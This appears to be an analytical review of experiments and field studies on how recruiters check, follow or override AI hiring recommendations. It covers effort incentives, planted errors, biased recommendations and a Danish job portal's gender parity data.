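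In the paper, recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, by a margin that could be chance. Popular accounts have gone beyond this data. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which claims that the recruiters with high-quality AI did worse.

### Experienced recruiters

Seventy-two per cent of the recruiters said they had considerable experience in the field. With the 75% AI, experienced recruiters' share of right decisions was 3.1 percentage points higher than without AI, while less experienced recruiters gained 0.4 points. With the almost perfect AI, the experienced recruiters gained 10.9 points and the less experienced 16.8. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters are more inclined to think for themselves, which helps when the AI is often wrong and does harm when it is almost always right.

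Dell'Acqua's evidence for this pattern is weak. The standard errors run from about two to four points, so any of these differences between experienced and less experienced recruiters could be due to chance. Experienced recruiters also didn't spend much more extra time with the 75% AI than the others did (10.9 seconds against 9.2). The pattern is still plausible, and *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a related conclusion in theory. In its model, AI improves the work of people who are good at verifying its output, while others sensibly delegate more and produce worse work.

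The paper's abstract also claims that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved, but in the results their advantage over recruiters without AI was 3.3 points in the first half of the 32 applications and 3.1 in the second.

### When checking stops being worth it

A recruiter who cares about her bonus and her time has reason to check a recommendation only if

chance the AI is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × value of the correction > cost of checking.

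Suppose a correction is worth 60 cents to her, checking reveals 80% of errors, and a check takes effort she values at 10 cents. The two amounts of money are close to the experiment's if each of the 32 decisions carried an equal share of the $20 bonus and recruiters valued ten seconds of effort at ten seconds' pay. If checking never makes her reject a correct recommendation, the results are as follows.

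| AI's error rate | Expected gain from a check | Does she check? | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12 cents | Yes | 95% |
| 15% | 7.2 cents | No | 85% |
| 5% | 2.4 cents | No | 95% |
| 2% | 1 cent | No | 98% |

The recruiter stops checking once the AI's error rate falls below about 21%. The second AI makes ten fewer errors than the first in every 100 recommendations, but she doesn't check its recommendations, and her checking had been removing 20 errors. Together, the recruiter and the AI now make ten more errors per 100 recommendations, even though the AI has improved and she has acted sensibly throughout.

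In Dell'Acqua's own model, the AI's signal about each applicant varies in strength, and the recruiter checks only when the signal leaves her unsure, which happens less often as the AI becomes more precise. Together, they are always right when the AI is useless, because she checks every applicant, and when it is perfect, because she doesn't need to check. They make mistakes in between, so their accuracy falls and then rises as the AI improves.

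The left side of that U depends on the assumption that a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the right answer. Dell'Acqua assumes this for simplicity and expects the basic tension to remain without it. But the pair loses less when checking stops if the checking was poor, and his unaided recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time. In the example above, if the recruiter mistakenly rejects more than 13% of the right recommendations while checking, the pair with the weaker AI falls below 85%, and the pair with the better AI does better even though nobody checks its recommendations.

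A better AI can also make a human-AI pair perform worse without the person working any less. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives this result from people counting the same evidence twice, as radiologists seemed to do with chest X-rays. People can also hold a strong AI back by giving its evidence too little weight. In the paper's data, workers gave that evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight, and the more capable of two language models did better alone than when paired with a worker.

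### When a better AI outweighs the lost effort

An unchecked AI is the better choice once it makes fewer errors than remain after a person checks a weaker AI. In the example, this happens when its error rate falls below 5%. In the experiment, recruiters working with the 75% accurate AI got about 25% of decisions wrong, while the 85% accurate AI alone got 15% wrong. An employer who cared only about accuracy should therefore have let the better AI decide alone. Collins draws this conclusion for simple prediction tasks like this one.

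There are other reasons to keep people attentive. An unchecked AI may repeat the same mistake about the same kind of applicant, for example because it is biased, and recruiters who never check its recommendations may lose the ability to do so. The task also gave recruiters little chance to contribute, because they saw only part of each application, never met the applicants, and so had no private information.

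Human checking can still be useful when the AI is more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met a list of legal requirements. The AI alone was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement, but people working with the AI were generally more accurate than either and caught most of its mistakes.

It is unclear how far Dell'Acqua's result applies to an ordinary hiring department. At the average speeds in the table, the whole job took 14 to 22 minutes of reading. His recruiters also knew their AI's accuracy and had just received feedback on eight decisions made with it. A recruiter who uses a system for a year without learning how rejected applicants would have performed might come to trust it far more, or far less.

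The algorithms predate the current generation of AI. A newer system might assess the same applications more accurately, though a CV gives only limited evidence of an applicant's maths ability. If the newer system's error rate fell to a few per cent, the drop in recruiters' effort would matter much less.

Collins raises a problem with the instructions, which differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters were told that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words could have changed how carefully they worked. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

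Replication matters because the study seems never to have appeared in a journal. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a page from the HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, cites it as a 2022 working paper. He registered his hypotheses and both accuracy measures in advance, but the registration was under embargo, so Collins could not check it when he wrote in December 2024.

### Paying people to check

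If recruiters skip checks because a correction is worth too little to them, an employer could pay them more for each correction. In the example, raising the value of a correction from 60 to 90 cents would again make it worthwhile to check the 85% AI. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might help, but he did not vary the bonus.

The evidence on bonuses comes from tasks other than recruitment. In one experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), 114 participants followed wrong advice less often when the bonus for good work was higher. But a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the radiologists who read chest X-rays with AI.

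How an employer pays the bonus also seems to matter. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) show that someone who isn't compensated for her effort will sometimes accept an AI's answer even when she knows she is more likely to be right. If being right instead of wrong is worth 10 units to her, and avoiding the effort of solving a case herself is worth 1, she will accept the AI's answer unless her own chance of being right is more than ten percentage points higher. The researchers propose a bonus for people who solve a case themselves and get it right.

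In a test of this, 180 people classified 30 distorted images under a five-minute limit. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they reached the correct answer independently. A third also earned 3p, plus 6p for independent correct answers, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low. The maximum pay was the same for all three. The bonus limited to low-confidence images reduced over-reliance and improved results, whereas the bonus available on every image led people to sacrifice accuracy to earn it.

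To pay recruiters for correct decisions, an employer must know which decisions were correct. This is difficult in hiring because nobody learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

### Warnings and planted errors

Researchers have also tested warnings, which are easier to implement, in hiring tasks. In *Check the box!* (2023), 93 people, mostly students, completed two rounds of choosing five of ten applicants, helped by a dashboard that rated them. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. They warned some participants that such systems make mistakes, and told others that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain it.

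In the first task, participants who received the warning opened an average of 15 pages of detailed assessments, compared with eight in the group that had only basic instructions. But they did not choose significantly better. They picked 4.4 of the five suitable applicants in each task, while the other group picked 4.1 in the first and 4.5 in the second. The warning also led them to rate their own decisions more highly. The notice about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices.

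Participants who looked at more detail tended to choose better, but this may be because careful people do both. *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) found the same link between searching and good selection, and reminders of responsibility or of the AI's shortcomings did not change that link. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, another personnel selection experiment, participants still failed to dismiss wrong recommendations when the AI's advice came with explanations.

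*Check the box!* suggests going further by regularly planting errors in the software's output and then telling users which ones they missed. Planted errors would suit hiring because the employer knows the right answer in those cases. They also directly measure whether users check the output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts judged an AI's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest.

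We don't know whether planted errors or random audits would make recruiters check more, and nobody seems to have tested random audits in hiring. *Check the box!* cites experiments in industrial process control in which people who encountered errors during training relied less on the system afterwards. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had a little of this experience too, because in the eight practice applications, those with the 85% accurate AI would have encountered about one error on average and those with the 75% accurate AI about two.

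## Experiments with biased hiring recommendations

Dell'Acqua could mark each of his AIs' recommendations right or wrong. Bias is harder to detect because each of a biased AI's recommendations may be acceptable on its own. For example, if a recruiter can interview two of four equally good applicants, any pair is an acceptable choice, but an AI that always recommends the two white applicants is discriminating.

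### Four equally qualified candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) built an experiment around such ties in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked them to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations. Eight were high-status, well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight were low-status, poorly paid jobs, such as housekeeper and usher.

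In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three. Two qualified candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate had experience in an unrelated job, and the researchers discarded any task in which someone picked him. In the remaining tasks, participants chose three of the four qualified candidates, so they always picked either two white men and one nonwhite man or one white man and two nonwhite men.

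ChatGPT-4o wrote the work histories, and 40 people rated how well each suited its job. For each occupation, the researchers kept the four histories with the most similar ratings. They signalled race by adding names and club memberships, such as a position in a Black student union.

Each participant did the first task without AI. The other three came in random order, with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The neutral AI recommended one candidate from each group, and the severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set a realistic level for the moderate bias, the researchers had three language models rank résumés. White candidates made up between 61% and 84% of those ranked highest, depending on the job's status and the comparison group. The moderately biased AI favoured either white or non-white candidates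 at these rates.

### What the 90% figure measures

The results cover 528 people and 1,526 tasks. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose two white candidates and one non-white candidate.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate preference for white candidates | 75% | 70% |
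| Moderate preference for non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

The widely quoted figure of 90% is how often participants gave the favoured group two of the three places when a severely biased AI made recommendations for high-status jobs. The favoured group therefore received 63% of all places, not 90%, since participants had to choose at least one candidate from each group. A favoured candidate had about a 95% chance of making the shortlist, while an equally qualified candidate from the other group had about a 55% chance. Without AI, every candidate's chance was about 75%.

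When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured white candidates about as often as it did. When it was severely biased and always favoured one group, they favoured that group 9 to 15 percentage points less often than it did. This gap is only weak evidence that some participants noticed the bias and resisted it, because any independent choice could only make the results less one-sided.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that people without AI chose white and non-white candidates equally. That fits the results for high-status jobs, but the estimate of 41% for low-status jobs is compatible with a modest preference. Participants may also have been unusually careful to look fair. The researchers hid the study's purpose, but the résumés mentioned race prominently, so participants may have suspected that the experiment was about race.

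### Little reason to disagree

Making the candidates equal isolates the AI's influence, but it also removes most reasons to override its recommendations. Someone who must choose three of four similar résumés needs a tie-breaker, and can follow the AI without lowering the quality of the shortlist. In a real applicant pool, a recruiter may see that someone the AI passed over is clearly better. The experiment therefore probably shows the AI's influence near its strongest, although employers with hundreds of applicants must often choose between people with similar résumés.

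The participants were also not all recruiters. When asked how much experience they had of hiring or managing people, 39% chose "a small amount", the most common of the three possible answers. Participants earned a flat $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and their choices had no real consequences. Hiring experience did not help to predict those choices, but the question measured it only crudely. To learn whether recruiters rely this heavily on recommendations at work, researchers need records from real vacancies.

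Participants chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of the original 2,300 tasks, or 15%. Dropping these tasks may slightly overstate how closely people followed the AI, because the AI never recommended that candidate and people who ignored its advice were more likely to choose him.

### Bias tests and doubts about the AI

Some employers use implicit association tests in their bias training. In the version that Wilson's team used, people sort words and pictures by race and by social status as fast as they can. People who sort faster when "white" and "high status" share a key are scored as associating the two. Some participants took the test before choosing candidates and the others afterwards.

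People who took the test first made less stereotypical choices. They were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, and about 13 points less likely to favour Asian candidates for low-status jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. People's scores did not predict their choices, so if the test had an effect, it may have worked simply by reminding them of stereotypes.

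Wilson and colleagues suggest that the test can make people more resilient to biased AI. This does not quite follow from the figures, which average over every kind of recommendation. A participant who leans towards Black candidates for high-status jobs will resist an AI that favours white candidates but more readily follow one that favours Black candidates. A shift in participants' preferences can therefore cancel out an AI's bias on average without making anyone better at recognising it.

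Doubting the AI only partly protected participants from its influence. After the tasks, the researchers asked them how good the recommendations had been and how much they had mattered. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were 45 points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates than when they had no AI.

Among people who said the recommendations had not been important, choices moved by an average of 4 points when a severely biased AI followed the stereotype, recommending only white candidates for high-status jobs or only non-white ones for low-status jobs. When it did the reverse, their choices moved by 49 points. Wilson's team suggests that people resist a bias they recognise from society and miss an unfamiliar one. They may also have been wary of appearing prejudiced, which would put them on guard against only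 the familiar kind. This analysis was exploratory, and people gave their opinions of the AI after making their choices.

### Classifiers with different biases

An earlier experiment used tasks with right answers. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) showed online workers eight short biographies without names and asked them to pick out the four people in a given occupation, such as surgeon. The other four people worked in an easily confused occupation, such as physician. Each group of four had two men and two women.

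Some participants worked alone, and others had recommendations from one of three sources: a neural network, a simpler model that relies on which words appear in the biography, or a random choice. The screen looked the same in each case and did not explain the recommendations. People working alone found between 52% and 61% of the right candidates, depending on the occupation. Those with the neural network found 61% to 70%, and those with the word-based model found 66% to 75%. Either model alone would have found at least 78%. Random recommendations made no significant difference.

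The next table shows gender bias in three of the six occupations. Each figure is the share of qualified women chosen minus the share of qualified men chosen, in percentage points, so a negative figure means bias against women.

| | Paralegals | Teachers | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | +9 | +10 | −6 |
| Word-based model alone | +23 | +4 | −16 |
| People with the word-based model | +15 | +7 | −16 |
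| Neural network alone | +11 | +3 | −7 |
| People with the neural network | +3 | +2 | −3 |
| People with random advice | +7 | +3 | −13 |

People who worked with the word-based model adopted its bias against women surgeons. With the neural network, people showed no significant bias in any occupation, although the network alone was biased in three of the six, according to the paper's table. For paralegals, people working with the network were less biased than either the people or the network alone. Copying the network's recommendations could not by itself produce that result, but chance could. Random advice does not favor male surgeons, so the 13-point gap with such advice also shows how much these figures can vary by chance.

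Participants accepted 70% to 81% of the word-based model's wrong recommendations. They accepted 50% to 66% of the neural network's, about the same as for random advice. Peng and colleagues suggest that people find a word-based model easier to understand and trust, but the participants never saw how it worked. Its mistakes may instead have looked more convincing. For example, a surgeon's biography containing words typical of a physician's could mislead a person as well as the model.

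### Professionals who knew their AI was biased

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran the experiment with the most relevant participants. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, knowing the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

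The applicants were real people, drawn from 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan they would repay. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums their chosen worker had done or how much their chosen borrower had repaid.

A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI, trained without the applicants' gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both and gave better grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans. The researchers told everyone which kind they had. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, explains that the researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

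The professionals followed the biased AI as often as the fair one. The report presents this as evidence that human oversight does not prevent discrimination, but the professionals hardly followed either AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit that ran the study, wrote in an earlier summary that they "largely ignored AI advice".

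The professionals earned less by ignoring the AI's advice. The workers they hired had done about 60 sums on average, with or without AI, which is no better than choosing at random. If they had always followed the generic, biased AI, the average would have been 65, compared with 61 for the fair AI. Because the professionals were paid by results, they had a financial reason to follow the biased AI despite the warning.

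Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing the woman in about 54% of mixed pairs when the applicants were otherwise alike. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. The two publications give conflicting accounts of the generic AI's effect. The conference paper reports that the generic AI turned the preference for women into a bias against them. The detailed results in the longer report show only a weaker preference for women overall and a reversal among male professionals.

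The generic AI made professionals less likely to choose Italian candidates. The effect was largest among the Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias without AI. The fair AI did not correct the German professionals' bias against Italian candidates.

Afterwards, the professionals rated the fair and generic AIs as equally fair, although they knew which one they had used. Their reported reliance on the AI was also unrelated to how often they followed its recommendations. An employer may therefore learn very little by asking reviewers whether its software is fair or whether they rely on it.

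### Accepting the AI's bias or adding one's own

Human review can fail to prevent discrimination because the reviewer accepts a biased recommendation or because she overrides a fair one to suit her own preferences. A simple formula shows how these failures interact. Let the gap be the difference in how often two equally qualified groups get chosen, and let f be the share of decisions in which the reviewer follows the AI. If she follows it equally often for both groups,

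final gap = f × AI's gap + (1 − f) × reviewer's own gap.

| | Final gap if she follows 90% of the time | Final gap if she follows 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI's gap 20 points, reviewer's gap zero | 18 points | 2 points |
| AI's gap zero, reviewer's gap 20 points | 2 points | 18 points |

Telling reviewers to trust the AI less reduces discrimination when the AI is more biased than they are, but increases it when the reviewers are more biased. An employer needs to know how biased the AI and the reviewers each are before giving that advice, and the override rate does not show either.

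By this rough measure, Wilson's participants followed the severely biased AI 70% to 80% of the time, while the European professionals followed even their AI's strongest recommendations only about 10% of the time. The tasks may explain much of the difference, because Wilson's participants needed a tie-breaker between similar candidates, whereas the professionals compared people who differed in age, education and income. The professionals had also stated which characteristics they preferred and seen a table of their answers before they chose, which may have encouraged them to stick to those preferences.

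The preferences were often discriminatory. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones, and these stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with the fair AI as without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their preferences and followed the generic one more often when its recommendations matched those preferences. A German who prefers Germans will agree more often with an AI that favors them, even if she never looks at its grades, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that professionals trusted an AI more when it matched their preferences.

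The researchers also tested whether a fair AI could make discrimination worse. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and a biased employer hires the man unless the woman is better by at least 2. With an accurate AI, the employer knows that the difference is 1 and hires the man. Without it, the employer might misjudge the two as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The experiment found no consistent sign of this effect, but the professionals used their AI's advice so little that it could hardly have helped them discriminate more precisely.

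### Seeing a pattern one file at a time

This kind of discrimination exists only across many recommendations, and a reviewer who opens one file sees only one. In Wilson's experiment, an unbiased AI that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would choose two from the same group a third of the time, so a single one-sided recommendation is no evidence of bias. Five in a row favouring white candidates would be strong evidence, because random selection would produce such a run about once in 7,800 attempts. But each participant saw only one task with the severely biased AI.

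Moderate bias takes much longer to detect. If an AI recommends 50% of qualified men and 40% of equally qualified women, a recruiter would need to tally its recommendations for nearly 400 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Peng's team measured the gaps for each occupation using 200 sets of biographies. The 16-point gap for surgeons amounts to one extra man for every three sets, and each participant in a given condition saw only one set.

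A tally would not be enough in practice, because real applicants differ. If an AI recommends fewer women, a recruiter must work out whether the women who applied had less relevant experience, and whether that experience matters for the job. A recruiter who reads only the top of a ranked list will not know who is missing. When several recruiters share the applications, each sees only part of the pattern.

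Sometimes a single file does reveal bias. The generic AI in the European experiment used gender directly and displayed a grade for each characteristic, so users could see it mark an applicant down for being a woman. An AI that penalises words or hobbies more common among women can produce the same gap between men and women without displaying a grade for gender.

Seeing that an AI is biased is not enough for a reviewer to decide whether to override a particular recommendation. In a sample screen in the conference paper, the AI recommends a young German man over a middle-aged Italian woman. It gives him better grades for gender, nationality and age, and gives both applicants the same grades for education, income and interview. If gender and nationality were ignored, he would still be slightly ahead because of his age, so the bias has widened his lead but probably not changed the recommendation.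 A reviewer who overrode every recommendation in which gender had counted would reverse many that a fair AI would also have made.

Anyone who can test the software directly can detect bias much more easily than the reviewer can, by submitting the same work history under different names and counting how often the recommendations change. Wilson's team used a similar method to measure the bias of the three language models, but notes that independent audits of hiring AI are extremely rare.

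Testing only the AI would miss any bias that reviewers add, so Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the decisions that people and AI reach together. An employer that records both the AI's recommendations and the final decisions can compare the gaps between groups in each. If the gaps are equally large, reviewers are not correcting the AI's bias, and if a gap appears only in the final decisions, they are adding their own. The employer would still have to allow for differences in qualifications, and a small firm may hire too few people to learn much.

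EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) suggests showing decision-makers data on their own performance and potential biases. Professionals the researchers interviewed had complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions were right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Nobody in the experiment received such data, so its effect is unknown. The data might well help a recruiter who has been favouring people like herself. It would help less when the AI is at fault, because learning that the AI recommends too few women does not tell her which rejected women to interview.

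## Recruiters and recommended candidates at a Danish job portal

A recruiter can correct an AI that recommends too few women only if she can find the women it left out. Recruiters at Jobindex, a recruitment agency and Denmark's largest job portal, can search its whole CV database themselves. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) used the logs of 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025 to measure whether women and men were equally likely to be selected by recruiters, by an AI, and by recruiters using the AI.

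### A list of 100 candidates that recruiters can skip

Companies pay Jobindex to look for people who might suit a vacancy. When a recruiter opens a job, she first gets a list of 100 candidates from an AI that compares the text of the job advert with each CV and predicts how well they match. She can check the list or skip it, and then search more than 180,000 CVs with keywords and filters such as education, location and languages. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) reports that she contacts about 23 people on average and encourages them to apply. She puts together her own shortlist rather than approving the AI's list, and can take many, few or none of her candidates from it.

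The search results hide each candidate's name, photo, date of birth and gender. Jobindex removed names and photos in September 2021 and stopped asking new users for their gender, so that recruiters would not take it into account. The researchers therefore inferred many candidates' gender from their first names. Their method was almost always right when it assigned a gender, but gender remained unknown for 22.6% of CVs. The trends were the same among candidates who had stated their gender.

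Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 jobs (63%) and skipped it for 21,695. According to NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, an earlier paper by Kaya and Bogers on the same system found that ingrained habits and a lack of trust in AI held back its use at first.

### Selection rates for women and men

Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance with a parity ratio, which divides women's chance of selection by men's:

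parity ratio = (women selected ÷ women available) ÷ (men selected ÷ men available).

Suppose 800 women and 1,000 men have CVs online, and recruiters contact 80 of the women and 125 of the men. The selection rates are 10% and 12.5%, so the ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a lower ratio means women were less likely than men to be contacted.

The researchers calculated the ratio for each month and averaged it over the 27 months. They did this for candidates whose entries recruiters saw, candidates whose full CVs recruiters opened, and candidates recruiters contacted. For the AI alone, they took its highest-ranked candidates for each job, as many as the recruiter had contacted. This represents what would have happened if Jobindex had contacted the AI's choices automatically.

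| Source of candidates | Seen | Opened | Contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's top candidates, all jobs | – | – | 0.699 |
| Recruiter's search, list skipped | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.813 |
| AI's list, when recruiters checked it | 0.650 | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| Recruiter's search after checking the list | 0.754 | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| List and later search combined | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.854 |

If the database held equal numbers of women and men, women would make up about 41 of every 100 top candidates on the AI's list. They would make up 45 of every 100 candidates contacted by recruiters who skipped the list, and 46 of every 100 contacted by recruiters who checked it. At 23 contacts a job, that difference amounts to one more woman contacted for every three or four jobs.

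Kaya and Bogers report that recruiters who checked the list contacted a significantly more balanced group than those who skipped it, and give the difference as 0.063. But the difference between the two groups' figures, 0.854 and 0.813, is 0.041. The paper also reports a comparison between 0.876 and 0.813, and that difference is 0.063. This may be only a copying error, since the paper gives the two comparisons different significance levels, but it makes the main result look about 50% larger than it is.

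### How many contacts came from the AI

Kaya and Bogers do not state how many of the contacted candidates came from the AI's list, but their ratios allow a rough estimate. The combined ratio of 0.854 must be a weighted average of 0.791 for candidates from the list and 0.876 for those from the later search. It lies about three-quarters of the way from 0.791 to 0.876, so about a quarter of the contacts, or six of 23, came from the list. The estimate is rough because the ratios are monthly averages and it is unclear how the researchers counted people who appeared in both the list and the search results.

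By this estimate, recruiters who checked the list left about 94 of its 100 candidates uncontacted. This 94% makes little sense as an override rate, because the AI recommends far more candidates than the 15 to 25 people Jobindex tells recruiters to contact.

### Whether checking the list made a difference

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the AI together are "more than the sum of its parts", and that looking at the AI's list improves the gender balance of the search that follows. The comparison can show this only if the jobs where recruiters checked the list resemble the jobs where they skipped it. But recruiters chose when to check it, often based on the industry or how difficult the job seemed. If they tended to check the list for office jobs and skip it for construction jobs, they would contact more women for the office jobs even if the list had no effect.

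The AI's lists can be used to test this, because it produced one for every job, whether or not the recruiter looked at it. Any difference between the lists for checked and skipped jobs must therefore come from the jobs. The ratio of women to men among the AI's top candidates was 0.710 on checked jobs and 0.699 on all jobs, which implies about 0.68 on skipped jobs. So the AI was already recommending more women, relative to men, for the jobs where recruiters went on to check the list.

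The recruiters' ratio was higher than that of the AI's top candidates by about 0.13 on skipped jobs and about 0.14 on checked jobs. Allowing for the difference between the jobs in this way shrinks the advantage of checking the list from 0.041 to about 0.01. The advantage disappears if the AI's full lists of 100 are used instead of its top candidates. This correction is crude, but it suggests that most of the apparent benefit of combining recruiters and AI came from the choice of jobs.

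The ratio of 0.876 for searches after checking the list is even harder to interpret. A recruiter who skips the list has to find all her candidates by searching, including those the AI would have recommended. A recruiter who has already taken six people from a list that leans towards men searches only for the rest. Her search may look more balanced only because she had already contacted some of the most obvious male candidates. It would be fairer to compare everyone she contacted with everyone contacted by a recruiter who skipped the list.

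Kaya and Bogers also found that the balance on checked jobs improved over the 27 months, and they suggest that recruiters learned the strengths and weaknesses of the recommendations. But the AI's unedited lists for those jobs also became more balanced, although nobody retrained the AI. Recruiters' learning cannot explain this second trend, but a change in the CVs or in the mix of jobs could explain both.

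Random assignment would avoid these problems. *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* (Horton, 2017) reports such an experiment in an online labour market, where only some employers received recommended workers. Employers who received recommendations filled 20% more of their technical vacancies than the control group, and there was no evidence that the recommended workers displaced others. The experiment measured hiring, not gender balance, but Jobindex could use the same design by hiding the list of recommended candidates for a random selection of jobs.

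### Choosing more women without seeing names

The comparison between recruiters and the AI alone is much stronger, because it uses the same jobs and the same number of candidates for each. Whether or not they checked the list, recruiters contacted a higher ratio of women to men than the AI would have.

How they did so with names and photos hidden is less clear. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention led to fairer choices, because the ratio was lowest among candidates recruiters only saw, higher among those whose CVs they opened, and highest among those they contacted. They also suggest recruiters may have aimed for a diverse shortlist, consciously or not. A recruiter could sometimes guess a candidate's gender from other details in the CV.

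Recruiters could also have produced this pattern without considering gender. Suppose the AI underrates women, so that a woman needs a better CV than a man to get onto the list. The women on the list will then, on average, match the job better than the men, and a recruiter who picks the best CVs will keep a larger share of the women than of the men. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the AI may have learned a bias against women from the years when recruiters still saw names and photos. Jobindex trained it on candidates' responses, and only people recruiters had contacted could respond.

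Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the parity ratio across jobs. The researchers think the shared search system may have made recruiters' results more alike. Recruiters could still differ in how well they chose candidates within each gender.

### Parity and quality

A shortlist can be more balanced by the parity ratio without being better, because the ratio counts everyone with a CV online as available, whether or not they suit the job. In a month with many vacancies for electricians, recruiters would contact more men even if they chose the best person every time, and the ratio would fall. Recruiters can therefore produce a ratio below 1 without discriminating, or a higher ratio without correcting the AI's mistakes.

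Kaya and Bogers partly addressed this by comparing women and men within each of 87 job categories. Recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men in 85% of the categories, so the overall gap does not come only from a large number of vacancies in male-dominated trades.

| Job category | Largest group among CVs | Parity ratio of those contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretary | 88% women | 2.43 |
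| Nurse and midwife | 71% women | 0.87 |
| Childcare | 64% women | 0.73 |
| Electrician | 81% men | 0.59 |
| Executive management | 75% men | 1.39 |

The researchers suggest that recruiters may try to compensate for a gender imbalance in a field. This would fit the ratios for childcare and executive management, but not those for medical secretaries or electricians. The categories are also broad, so an office manager and a fitter could belong to the same trade but suit different vacancies. The paper gives these ratios only for all contacted candidates. Separate figures for checked and skipped jobs within each category would have been a better test of whether the AI's list helped.

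The logs do not record whom the companies hired, and Jobindex rarely finds out. Hoffman and colleagues, by contrast, could judge managers' exceptions to a job test by how long the new workers stayed. Jobindex does know that, of the candidates recruiters contacted, 15% responded positively, 14% responded negatively and 71% did not respond. Shortlists with a higher parity ratio had a very slightly higher share of positive responses. Gender balance accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation, but there was no sign that contacting more women made candidates less interested. A positive response shows that a person wants to hear more about the job, not that they would be good at it.

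Gender may not be the most important kind of bias here either. For their 2025 interview study, Kaya and Bogers surveyed 246 job seekers, of whom 74 said they had been treated unfairly while looking for work. Those 74 suspected age as the cause far more often than gender. Kaya and Bogers also interviewed 40 people, including recruiters, job seekers and company representatives, to find out which fairness measures suited them, and took the parity ratio from that work. They have not yet published the same comparison for age.

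Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only author with access to the data, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis. The conclusion that recruiters and AI work best together also supports how the company already operates. However, the paper does report that the company's AI favoured men and that its recruiters contacted women at a lower rate.

### Recruiters who felt in control

Recruiters at Jobindex can see which candidates came from the AI. It can be harder to tell where generative AI, which writes text on request, has influenced a decision. Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 people in the United States who used generative AI for hiring (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026). The interviewees, most of them recruiters, worked in fields including technology, healthcare and publishing.

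Nearly all the recruiters said that they alone made the hiring decisions and that the AI only helped with minor tasks. Surati and colleagues, who call the AI an "invisible architect" of the decision, think these tasks were less minor than the recruiters believed. The AI wrote job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and summarised résumés and interviews. A recruiter who scores an interview herself may therefore be applying AI-written criteria to an AI-written summary.

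A director of recruitment said his team had used an AI-written rubric without reading it carefully. Nobody noticed that the seventh item should not have been there, and the candidates ended up in the wrong order. No one overrode the AI because no one thought of the rubric as a recommendation. Another participant passed AI summaries of interviews to the hiring manager and said that people very rarely went back to the transcript.

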